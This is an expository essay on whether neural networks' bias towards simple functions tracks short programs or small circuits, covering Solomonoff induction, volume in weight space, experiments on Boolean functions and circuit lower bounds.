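# Do neural networks favour short programs or only small circuits, and can gradient descent find them?

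## Programs, circuits and the three questions to be answered

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many different combinations of weights match the examples equally well, and most of the functions that fit would do badly on new examples. Yet trained networks tend to do well on them. One popular explanation is that networks tend towards simple functions, and that the regularities in real data are mostly simple too.

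How much this explains depends on what "simple" means. A function can be simple because a small circuit computes it, or because a short program does. The two measures often agree, but they can differ greatly, because a short program may run for a very long time, while a circuit needs gates for every step. Theorists of deep learning disagree about which measure, if either, describes the functions that networks favour, and about whether gradient descent finds simple functions.

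### Functions and circuits

The problem is easiest to state for Boolean functions, which take a fixed number n of bits and return one bit. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. With n = 7, that is 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose a learner is given the right answers for 64 of the inputs. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions still match these answers, and on any unseen input exactly half of them return 1. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a count of this kind to show that a learner with no prior preference among functions cannot beat chance on new inputs. Networks that do beat chance on new inputs must therefore favour some functions over others before they see any data.

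A circuit is a set of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) with wires that run from the inputs to the output and never loop back. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. Parity, for example, is the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. For two bits a and b, the formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) computes parity with four gates. Six copies in a chain handle seven bits, so the parity of seven bits has a circuit size of at most 24. A circuit works for inputs of only one length, so parity on 1,000 bits needs a different circuit, which takes 3,996 gates with the same construction. Finding the smallest circuit for a given function is a hard search problem. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) recounts that people have studied this problem since the 1950s and know no method much better than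 brute force.

### Programs and universal machines

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape and a head that moves along it, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. With different tables, the machine can do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting them. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and behaves exactly as that machine would. This description is a program. An ordinary computer is a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite.

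The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on some fixed universal machine. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K_U(f) and K_V(f) differ by at most c for every f. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs.

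Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that although this constant becomes negligible as objects get longer, a suitable choice of machine can make the gap as large as one likes for any particular object. This can matter in small experiments. A Boolean function of seven bits is a table of 128 entries, so no such function needs a program much longer than 128 bits, and an interpreter could easily be longer than that. No algorithm computes K(f) for every f, so experimenters use stand-ins, typically the length of a function's table after a standard compression program has shrunk it.

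Parity has a short program that works for inputs of any length: keep one bit in memory, flip it whenever the next input bit is 1, and stop at the end of the input. The circuit for parity is longer than the program only because it repeats the body of the loop once per input bit. The gap can be far larger for programs that run much longer than it takes to read their input. According to Jacot, choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data is a worse strategy than choosing the shortest program roughly when the program's running time greatly exceeds the length of its description.

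Each measure gives a prior, which assigns probabilities to functions before any data arrive. A program prior halves a function's probability for each extra bit of program length. A circuit prior does the same for each extra bit needed to describe the circuit.

### Solomonoff induction and the padding argument

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses a program prior, in which every program that might be generating the data gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. When a new bit arrives, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit, then rescales the weights. Its next prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This is ordinary Bayesian updating with an unusually large set of hypotheses. If a predictor's loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability it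 gave to that bit, then the method's total loss on any data exceeds that of any given program by at most that program's length in bits.

Nobody can compute this average, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce a next prediction and which will run forever without producing one. Turing proved that no program can decide this in general (the halting problem). A second argument, which Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that no computable substitute can learn to predict every computable sequence. If one could, we could build a sequence by running that predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never give its next bit a probability above one half, which contradicts the assumption that it eventually gets every computable sequence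 right.

Solomonoff's weights 2^−ℓ also follow from a prior with no explicit preference for short programs, by the padding argument. Suppose a universal machine has a program tape of exactly 100 bits, each set by a coin toss, so that all tapes are equally likely. Suppose also that f has a 30-bit program and that the machine reads no further once that program ends. The other 70 bits can then take any values without affecting the computation, so 2^70 of the 2^100 possible tapes compute f in this way. If the shortest program for a function g has 40 bits, only 60 bits are free, and 2^60 tapes run that program. Random tapes therefore run the program for f 2^10 = 1,024 times as often as the program for g. As shares of all tapes, f gets 2^−30 and g gets 2^−40, which are Solomonoff's weights.

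Some researchers hope to use this to get from programs to networks. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a talk in which Lucius treated the settings of a network's weights as the tapes. If simple functions leave more of the weights free, they should fill exponentially more of weight space. Lucius called the slides an oversimplified story, and the other two disputed several parts of it. *From SLT to AIT* (2025), a later and more careful treatment from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, derives an error bound for Bayesian learning with networks along these lines, but leaves open how closely a uniform prior over weights resembles a uniform prior over programs.

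### Networks as maps from weights to functions

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Signals travel once from input to output, so the network has the shape of a circuit with units in place of gates. A recurrent network instead keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and applies the same weights to that state at each step as it works through the input. Those weights act like the body of a loop, so a description of the network can list them just once, however many steps the network runs.

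Training starts from random weights, often drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It then lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the directions from a small random batch of examples at each step.

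The distribution of the starting weights is a prior over weights, and it induces a prior over functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the map that takes a setting θ of all the weights to the function f_θ that the network computes. Their main test case was a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output. Its 2,001 weights and biases are enough to express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs.

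Many settings land on the same function. Swap two hidden units along with their connections and nothing changes in the output; each layer of 40 units allows about 8 × 10^47 such rearrangements. Or give a unit a very negative bias, so that it never fires. Its outgoing weights then make no difference, which is the nearest thing a network has to spare bits on a tape (though the bias itself has to stay low, so the freedom is not complete). The volume of a function is the share of weight space that computes it, under the stated distribution p over weights:

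P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f before any training.

### Three questions

With these definitions the claim that networks favour simplicity divides into three.

1. Does volume favour simple functions? In other words, do random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones?
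2. Is the simplicity in question that of small circuits or that of short programs?
3. Does the optimiser end where the volume is, or where the training objective is lowest, or somewhere else that depends on the path it took?

These three questions need separate answers. A measurement on random weights does not establish that trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction, because each step of that inference can fail.

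On volume, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the functions their random networks computed most often were highly compressible. But a function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean expression, and with how little its output changed when the inputs did. These measures tend to move together on seven bits, so the experiment cannot show which of them volume tracks. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in their inputs. Such functions are simple by many measures, but the paper is explicit that not all simple functions are insensitive in this way, and that some are unlikely to turn up. Parity is an obvious candidate because it has a short program and a small circuit, but its output changes whenever any single bit does.

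Sterkenburg makes a related objection to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), which uses a compression algorithm as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and reports a qualitative likeness between learning in networks and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg argues that a prior that matches one compressor is a particular bias that suits particular data, and that calling it a proxy for the universal prior adds nothing. This seems right about what the measurements alone establish, but it does not show that the stronger claim is false for some other architecture.

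The obvious architectures to try are those that can run programs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that small feedforward networks can encode small circuits directly, and that adding recurrence and an external memory turns circuits into universal machines. But a network that can run every program may not favour short ones. The padding argument requires the leftover weights to be free to take any value, and universality does not guarantee that they are. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs.

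How the optimiser behaves is a separate question. To draw conclusions about trained networks from volume, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume, informally, that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that this is approximately true, and that across many data sets and architectures SGD reaches functions about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data. In the discussion of Lucius's slides, Kaarel and Dmitry gave the standard counterexample, in which the target is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Linear algebra easily recovers the subset from examples, but networks trained by gradient descent struggle to learn it. Gradient descent moves in small steps from its current weights, so it can miss a solution that is simple, or even occupies a good deal of volume,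 if no downhill path leads to it.

The lowest point of the training objective may also lie outside the region that holds most of the volume of weight space. The clearest example is Musat (2026), *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, which studies a looped transformer. This version of the architecture behind today's language models applies one block of weights repeatedly and gains memory as it runs, with each weight stored to a fixed precision. Many training recipes penalise large weights. Musat proves that for this network the smallest total size of weights that computes f grows like K(f)/log K(f), so a suitable penalty makes a nearly shortest program the best possible solution. Musat's preliminary results suggest that random weights do not favour short programs in the same way. If the weights of ever larger networks are drawn independently from a common distribution, then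 either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the distributions that make small weights rare could still favour short programs in some other way. The theorem also concerns only the global minimum of the objective and does not show that gradient descent would reach it.

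## How random weights favour simple functions in feedforward networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used an inequality from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with Kolmogorov complexity, to explain why their random networks kept computing compressible functions. The inequality gives an upper bound on the volume of complicated functions but no lower bound on the volume of simple ones. Much of the disagreement about what the experiments mean comes from that difference.

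### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a network has finitely many weight settings, as any network in a computer's memory does. Each function f then has a definite probability P(f), and a standard coding scheme can give likely functions short labels: f gets a label of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If one random network in 1,024 computes f, its label has about ten bits. A program can rebuild the whole scheme by running through every weight setting and tallying the results, and can then look up which function a label belongs to. For a real network this would take absurdly long, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. So

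K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c is the number of bits it takes to describe the architecture, the distribution over weights and the lookup procedure. Rearranged, this gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c).

Since K(f) is uncomputable, the experiments use a looser form that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 for input-output maps of many kinds:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the stand-in but not on f.

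The constant b absorbs c, which could easily exceed the complexity of every function of seven bits. The proved inequality would then rule out nothing, which is the same problem that the choice of universal machine causes for functions this small. The constant a sets how steeply the upper bound falls as complexity grows. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions With Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) estimate a roughly by counting the functions that the network can compute, taking the logarithm, and dividing by the largest value of K̃ among them. They also note that the rigorous result covers only the true K, and only when K(f) is large enough. It is not fully understood why computable stand-ins for K work so well on small systems.

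The bound also does not show that any bias exists. A network that computed all 2^128 functions equally often would satisfy it, and so would a network that could compute only the two constant functions. Mingard and colleagues note that arguments of this kind presuppose bias and predict only that any strong bias will be towards simplicity. For these arguments to apply, the map from weights to functions must also be nonlinear and easy to describe, have many more inputs than outputs, and not produce mainly pseudorandom strings like the digits of π, which have short programs but look random to a compressor. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition perhaps the least understood.

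### What random sampling found

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the seven-input network's weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most frequent function has a probability proportional to 1/r. Across all 2^128 possible functions, the law gives the most frequent one a probability of about 1.1% and the least frequent about 3 × 10^−41. The paper's estimate that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude is based on this law, but the sample can span only about ten of them, and the rest is extrapolation. If the law holds throughout, only about 10^8 of the 3.4 × 10^38 functions are probable enough to appear at least once, on average, in 10 billion samples.

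The main measure of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm. It treats the function's 128 outputs, listed in numerical order of their inputs, as a string. The algorithm cuts this string from left to right into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything that came earlier, and counts the pieces. It then does the same from right to left, and the score is the average of the two counts multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. In a sample of 100 million networks, every high-probability function had a low score. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions gave nearly the same ranking curve, and networks with more hidden layers, up to eight, favoured simple functions more strongly.

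The bias also appears in a network closer to those used in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues labelled 1,000 small photographs using 250 random settings of a four-layer image network, and estimated the probability of each labelling. More probable labellings had fewer images close to a boundary between labels. However, this is a measure of smoothness and gives little information about program length.

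One can prove that the bias towards simple functions exists in a perceptron, a much simpler network with no hidden layer. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and returns 1 if the sum is positive. Mingard and colleagues studied perceptrons with no bias term and with weights as likely to be positive as negative. They proved that the number of inputs mapped to 1, out of the 2^n possible inputs, is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1.

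An example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows why. Let the weights have sizes 3 and 1, with random signs. If both weights are positive, the weighted sum is positive for three of the four input combinations. It is positive for two combinations when the weights are (+3, −1), one when they are (−3, +1), and none when they are (−3, −1). Each choice of signs has probability 1/4, so each count does too. The general proof shows that each choice of signs gives a different count, whatever the sizes of the weights.

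With seven inputs, the perceptron computes the constant function 0 with probability exactly 1/128. A uniform choice among all Boolean functions would produce it with probability 2^−128. The perceptron can compute only seven functions that return 1 for exactly one input, and these share a probability of 1/128. Far more functions share the 1/128 for each number of 1s near the middle, so each gets much less on average. The bias is therefore towards low entropy, meaning that the outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Mingard and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, each extra ReLU layer strengthens this bias.

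Entropy is a crude measure of simplicity. Lopsided functions have low entropy and short logical formulas, because one can list their few exceptions, but the function that returns its last input bit is also very simple and has the maximum entropy. Among perceptron functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, such patterns were the most common, so the bias towards simple functions is not only a bias towards low entropy. Among functions of equal entropy, the bias was stronger with Gaussian weights than with uniform ones.

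### Weakening the bias

So far, the evidence shows only that random networks favour simple functions and that trained networks generalise. A better test of whether the bias explains the generalisation would change the bias and see whether generalisation changes with it. This is hard to do with ReLU networks, because their bias barely changes when the weights get larger. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 published version of the paper that Sterkenburg criticises. As the random weights of a deep tanh network grow, it enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs receive unrelated outputs.

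Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and seven Boolean inputs. They raised the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8, and trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it classified them all correctly. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 did clearly worse on the other 64 inputs than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the chaotic networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−K/2), a function of complexity 20 is 2^40 times as likely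 as one of complexity 100, but there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so their total probability is 2^40 times as large. The slope a in the bound therefore determines whether the preference for simplicity is strong enough to offset the number of complex functions. At σ_w = 1 the total probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity, and at σ_w = 8 it was heavily concentrated on complex functions.

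The same pattern appeared on standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, where larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. This is good evidence that the prior over functions matters for generalisation, but weaker evidence about which kind of simplicity matters. A chaotic network is by definition sensitive to small changes in its input, so raising σ_w makes functions more sensitive as well as less compressible, and either change could explain the extra errors.

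### Four measures of simplicity

Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity and entropy, two other measures appear in this work. Sensitivity is the chance that flipping one random input bit changes the output. The length of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is the number of variables in the shortest formula that joins several AND clauses with ORs, such as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND c), which has length four. Applied to a few functions of seven bits, the measures give quite different answers:

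| Function | Lempel-Ziv | Entropy | Sensitivity | DNF length | Gates that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of all seven bits | 17.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 7 | 6 |
| Last input bit | 21 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of all seven bits | about 91 | 1 | 1 | 448 | 24 |

All four functions have very short programs and small circuits, but parity has the highest possible entropy, sensitivity and DNF length. Even the compressor gives it a fairly high complexity score. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues' simple, medium and complex targets scored 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5.

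Probability correlated with all of these measures, but Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that entropy alone does not explain the network's bias. Among targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the trained network still made more errors on those with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. It also generalised on some targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, and they suggest that its bias captures something deeper than this compressor can detect. They may be right, but the targets came from random settings of the same network, and we would expect a network to learn its own typical functions easily, whatever kind of simplicity it favours.

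*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a later model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights correspond one to one with DNF formulas. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details. Each hidden unit represents one clause of the formula. The weight from an input to that unit is 1 if the clause requires the input to be 1, −1 if it requires the input to be 0, and 0 if it ignores the input. The unit's bias is set so that the unit fires exactly when its clause is true. The output unit takes the OR of the hidden units and may flip the result.

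With four inputs there are 65,536 functions, and 100 million random draws produced all but 631 of them. A function's probability followed its DNF length much more closely than its Lempel-Ziv complexity. Parity was among the missing functions, although on four bits it needs only 12 gates and a very short program. Each of the eight hidden units has 3^4 = 81 possible clauses, and the network computes parity only if the units hold eight particular clauses, once each, in any order. This has probability 8!/3^32, or about 2 × 10^−11. If all functions were equally likely, parity's probability would be 1.5 × 10^−5, about 700,000 times as high.

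This network therefore favours short formulas of one restricted shape rather than small circuits in general. That bias makes parity over many bits hard to learn. In Mingard's experiments with seven inputs, a sampler that approximates Bayesian learning never beat chance on the parity of six or seven bits, and on the parity of all seven it got worse with more data. The thesis shows how this can happen with the parity of four bits. If the training set is the first half of the truth table, the shortest formula that fits it is the parity of the last three bits, which is wrong on every remaining input.

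It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary networks. The biases in the model depend on the other weights, and if the hidden layer is very wide, almost every random setting computes a constant function. Mingard notes that this does not happen in standard networks on Boolean data.

### Why seven bits are too few

With tables this small, even a better measure probably couldn't settle whether volume follows program length or circuit size. Every function of seven bits has a program not much longer than its table and a circuit of fewer than 200 gates. The circuit can use six of the bits to select an entry from a list and the seventh to get the output from that entry. This leaves little room for the two measures to differ, even for a function whose program runs for a long time.

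The best test case would be a table that looks random but has a short program, such as the first 128 binary digits of π. If volume followed program length, this table should have more volume than a typical random one. But on most machines the program for π is not much shorter than 128 bits, so even a prior that favoured short programs would give the table only a tiny probability. Ten billion draws can detect functions with probabilities down to about 2^−33. The sampling experiments have only observed functions more probable than that, and in that range the functions with short programs, small circuits or short formulas and the smooth functions are largely the same.

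### Simple functions with little volume

A function with a large volume has a short program, up to the constant. For networks to resemble Solomonoff induction, every function with a short program must also have a large volume. But a small volume doesn't imply that a function is complex. It means that nearly all the weights must take particular values to compute the function, so a description that lists the weights must be long. The function may still have a much shorter description that the network cannot use.

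A trivial program can copy each input to the corresponding output, but a fully connected network with random weights is very unlikely to do so. In a network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the weights on every input come from the same distribution, so shuffling the inputs does not change the prior. The network is therefore exactly as likely to compute any particular scrambled copy, such as one in which output 1 equals input 37, output 2 equals input 5 and so on. There are 64! such functions, including the unscrambled copy, so copying has a probability of at most 1/64!, or about 2^−296.

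Training data may not correct the bias towards constant outputs. If a network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only odd ones, the last bit is always 1, so always outputting 1 for that bit fits the data as well as copying it. Constant functions take up more volume in weight space, so the network will tend to get even numbers wrong.

Recognising palindromes runs into the same problem. The program compares the first bit with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Random weights in a fully connected network are no more likely to produce this pairing than any other, and there are about 2^146 ways to pair up 64 inputs. The probability of the palindrome function is therefore at most 2^−146.

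Interpreting "simple" as "smooth" in these networks fits much of the evidence, including the trouble with parity, but it does not explain copying, which is very smooth because changing one input bit changes only one output bit. The network has no built-in pairing of inputs with outputs, and neither does a circuit description. Listing the source of each of 64 outputs takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits whether the wiring is orderly or scrambled, while a program can state the orderly version in one line. In this example, the volume looks much more like a circuit prior than a program prior.

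Dingle and his co-authors have a partial result in the other direction. They show that a randomly drawn output usually has a probability close to the upper bound, on a logarithmic scale. But random draws almost never produce a simple function with very little volume, so the result does not limit how many such functions exist.

### The infinite-width objection

In the discussion of Lucius's slides, Kaarel Hänni tentatively argued that infinitely wide networks behave like a kernel method rather than a circuit prior. A kernel method makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. As the layers of a random network get wider, the joint distribution of its outputs on any set of inputs approaches a Gaussian determined by the kernel. For fully connected networks, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them.

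Suppose the target is the parity of 20 particular bits out of 40. A circuit for it needs 76 gates, and about 16 bits are enough to describe each gate, so the whole circuit takes roughly 1,200 bits. A Bayesian learner with a circuit prior would then make at most about 1,200 mistakes before it learned the function, by the same reasoning that bounds the loss of Solomonoff's method.

Kernel regression, the simplest kernel method, always returns a weighted sum of similarity functions, one for each training example. There are about 1.4 × 10^11 ways to choose 20 bits out of 40, and the resulting parities are all uncorrelated. A million similarity functions can therefore capture, on average, no more than 0.0007% of each parity. Because the kernel treats all these parities alike, the expected share is no higher for any particular choice of bits. A kernel cannot build an intermediate result and reuse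 it, which is how a circuit stays small.

Real networks have finite width, and during training they can develop new internal features, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The objection therefore applies to volume in very wide networks and does not settle what training adds. It still affects how to read the Boolean experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the infinite-width formula closely matched the frequencies they sampled from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, on sets of ten images. Mingard and colleagues found that it also closely matched the results of training on seven-bit functions, which they take as a sign that network size is unimportant at this level of detail. These matches also mean that a kernel method reproduces the main results, so those results cannot be evidence for a circuit prior, let alone a program prior.

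### No prior is free of assumptions

Sterkenburg argues that no prior that favours simplicity is free of assumptions. Even Solomonoff's depends on the choice of universal machine, and a machine with parity or the digits of π built in would rank functions differently. In a neural network, the architecture has the same role as the machine. A fully connected network gives copying no advantage over its scrambled versions, but a network that applied the same small set of weights at every position could give copying a very large advantage.

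When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on truly random functions, it did no better than guessing on unseen inputs, and sometimes worse. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally well on unseen inputs, so a network's bias toward certain functions helps only when the functions we want it to learn tend to be among them. Calling the favoured functions "simple" does not show that they are the ones we need. For images the bias evidently does help, at least in part, but images are mostly smooth, and smoothness is the one kind of simplicity that nearly all of these measurements have in common.

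## Why a short program can need a large circuit

On inputs much longer than seven bits, a function with a short program may need an enormous circuit. At any one input length, the reverse gap is never large, because a small circuit always yields a fairly short program.

### Converting circuits into programs and back

We can turn a circuit into a program by numbering its inputs and gates, then listing each gate's type and the numbers of the signals that feed it. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (Tonon, 2025) treats circuits this way, as descriptions of truth tables. In a circuit with s gates and n inputs, each type takes two bits and each signal number takes about log₂(s + n), so the list has about s(2 log₂(s + n) + 2) bits. Adding a short interpreter that evaluates the gates one by one gives a program whose length grows as s log s. For the parity of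 1,000 bits, the chain of 3,996 gates becomes a list of about 112,000 bits. The loop that flips one bit in memory is far shorter, so the conversion can produce a much longer program than necessary.

The size of the circuit built from a program depends on how long the program runs. The obvious method lays out the machine's whole tape at every step, with a small block of gates for each cell. In T steps the head can reach about T cells, so this takes about T² blocks, most of which only copy a cell that the head did not touch. In 1979 Pippenger and Fischer avoided most of this copying by first rewriting the machine so that its heads move on a fixed schedule, whatever the data. This makes the run longer by a factor of about log T, but the cells touched at each step are now known in advance, so each step needs only a constant number of gates and the total is about T log T. For a million steps,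 that is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

Unrolling a program into a circuit may not give the smallest circuit for its function. A circuit with fewer than 3 × 2^n gates can compute any function of n bits by looking up the output in a stored table, however slow the function's program is. So proving that a short program has no small circuit requires ruling out every small circuit, including those that work nothing like the program.

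### A short program that no small circuit can match

A counting argument shows that almost all functions from 20 input bits to one output bit need more than 32,748 gates. A truth table with 20 input bits has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A circuit with 32,748 gates has 32,768 = 2^15 signals, including the 20 inputs. Describing each gate takes 32 bits, 2 for its type and 15 for each of its two inputs, so describing the whole circuit takes 1,047,936 bits. Circuits of this size or smaller can therefore compute at most 2^1,047,936 functions, which is 2^−640 of the total.

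This count treats the same gates listed in a different order as a different circuit. Once we correct for that, circuits with up to 52,428 gates (2^20/20) still compute only about 2^898,000 functions, so nearly every function of 20 bits needs more gates. Claude Shannon made the general form of this argument in 1949. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) states that, with probability approaching 1, a random function of n bits needs a circuit of size at least on the order of 2^n/n.

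Most of these functions have no short program either, but one does. Its program goes through the truth tables on n bits in numerical order and tests each against every circuit with at most 2^n/n gates. When it reaches a table that none of these circuits matches, it stops and returns that table's entry for the given input. Such a table exists for n = 20 and all larger n, by a counting argument. The program would need only a few thousand bits of ordinary code, and the code is the same for every n. The function's smallest circuit has more than 2^n/n gates, so the gap is exponential in n.

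A short program can't use the same trick to find the first function that has no short program. If it did, it would itself be a short program for that function, which is a contradiction. The search fails because it would have to determine which programs eventually halt, and no program can do that in general. The search through circuits works because every circuit finishes.

The argument also applies to neural networks. Take a feedforward network with 20 binary inputs and 30,000 weights of 32 bits each. It has 2^960,000 possible weight settings, which is fewer than the number of Boolean functions of 20 inputs. If we list those functions in a fixed order, there is therefore a first one that no setting computes. A short program can find it by trying every setting. This function has a short program, but its volume is exactly zero whatever distribution the random weights are drawn from.

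### What remains unproved for fast programs

The search program could never finish in practice, because for n = 20 it has to test about 2^1,500,000 circuits against a single table before it can conclude that none matches. Complexity theorists have tried to find functions that also need large circuits but take less work to compute. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) recounts that Kannan found functions in 1982 that need circuits of size 2^n/n. An exponential-time machine can compute them if three alternating rounds of "there is" and "for all" don't count toward its running time. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) describes work from 2024 that needs only two rounds. Nobody has proved such a bound for functions that an exponential-time machine can compute without these rounds.

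A program that runs in polynomial time never needs an exponentially large circuit, because its steps can be unrolled into gates. For example, n³ steps become only about n³ log n gates. It is not known how much smaller than the unrolled program the best circuit can be. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) gives about 3.1n gates as the best lower bound, as of April 2026, for any specific function with a polynomial-time program. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites a later bound of almost 4n by Mishra and Santhanam. Both bounds are for circuits whose gates can compute any function of two bits, so they differ by a constant factor from counts of AND, OR and NOT gates.

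The first lower bound on circuit size that grows faster than the number of input bits, N, came in November 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits it to Daniel Weis, who derived it from a theorem in OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. The bound applies to a function that takes a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each and returns 1 if no word occurs twice. A short program can compute this function by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring words. Weis showed that a circuit needs at least about N(log N)^η gates, for some unspecified positive number η.

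This bound rules out circuits of linear size, but it doesn't rule out even a linear-time program, since N steps may unroll into N log N gates. Zhou extends the bound to some encodings of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Most complexity theorists expect satisfiability to need circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial, but no one has proved this for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check.

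*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026), also from November, proves that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that some function whose positive answers can be checked in exponential time needs more than 2^n/(2n) gates. The second is that a version of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP holds. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials that are roughly the algebraic counterparts of efficient computation and efficient checking. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies the second statement. The theorem therefore can't be used to establish the first, which remains open.

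The exponential gap has been proved only for programs too slow to run. For fast programs, the best circuit may need far fewer gates than the running time suggests, and the proved lower bounds on circuit size barely exceed the length of the input. The claim that a practical task has a short program but must have a huge circuit therefore relies on a conjecture.

### Paying for a loop once or at every step

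A prior depends on how many bits a description takes, so gate count alone doesn't determine it. Listing every gate of an unrolled loop separately takes more bits for each repetition, even though the repetition adds almost no information.

Take Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a ring of cells that each hold 0 or 1. If a cell holds c and its left and right neighbours hold l and r, its next value is (c OR r) AND NOT (l AND c AND r), which takes five gates. A ring of 64 cells needs 320 gates per step, so 1,000 steps need 320,000 gates. Let the function be the value of one chosen cell after those 1,000 steps. The cost of describing the computation depends on what the description can reuse:

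| What the description lists | Gates listed | Bits, without the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Every gate at every step | 320,000 | 12,800,000 |
| One step, and the number of steps | 320 | 6,410 |
| One cell's rule, and the numbers of cells and steps | 5 | 57 |

If the number of steps doubles to 2,000, the full list grows to about 27 million bits, while the other two descriptions each need one more bit to write the larger number. The 320,000 gates are only an upper bound, because a much smaller circuit may be able to predict the cell's final value without following every step. Nobody has found a general shortcut for Rule 110, which can imitate any Turing machine if the ring is large enough.

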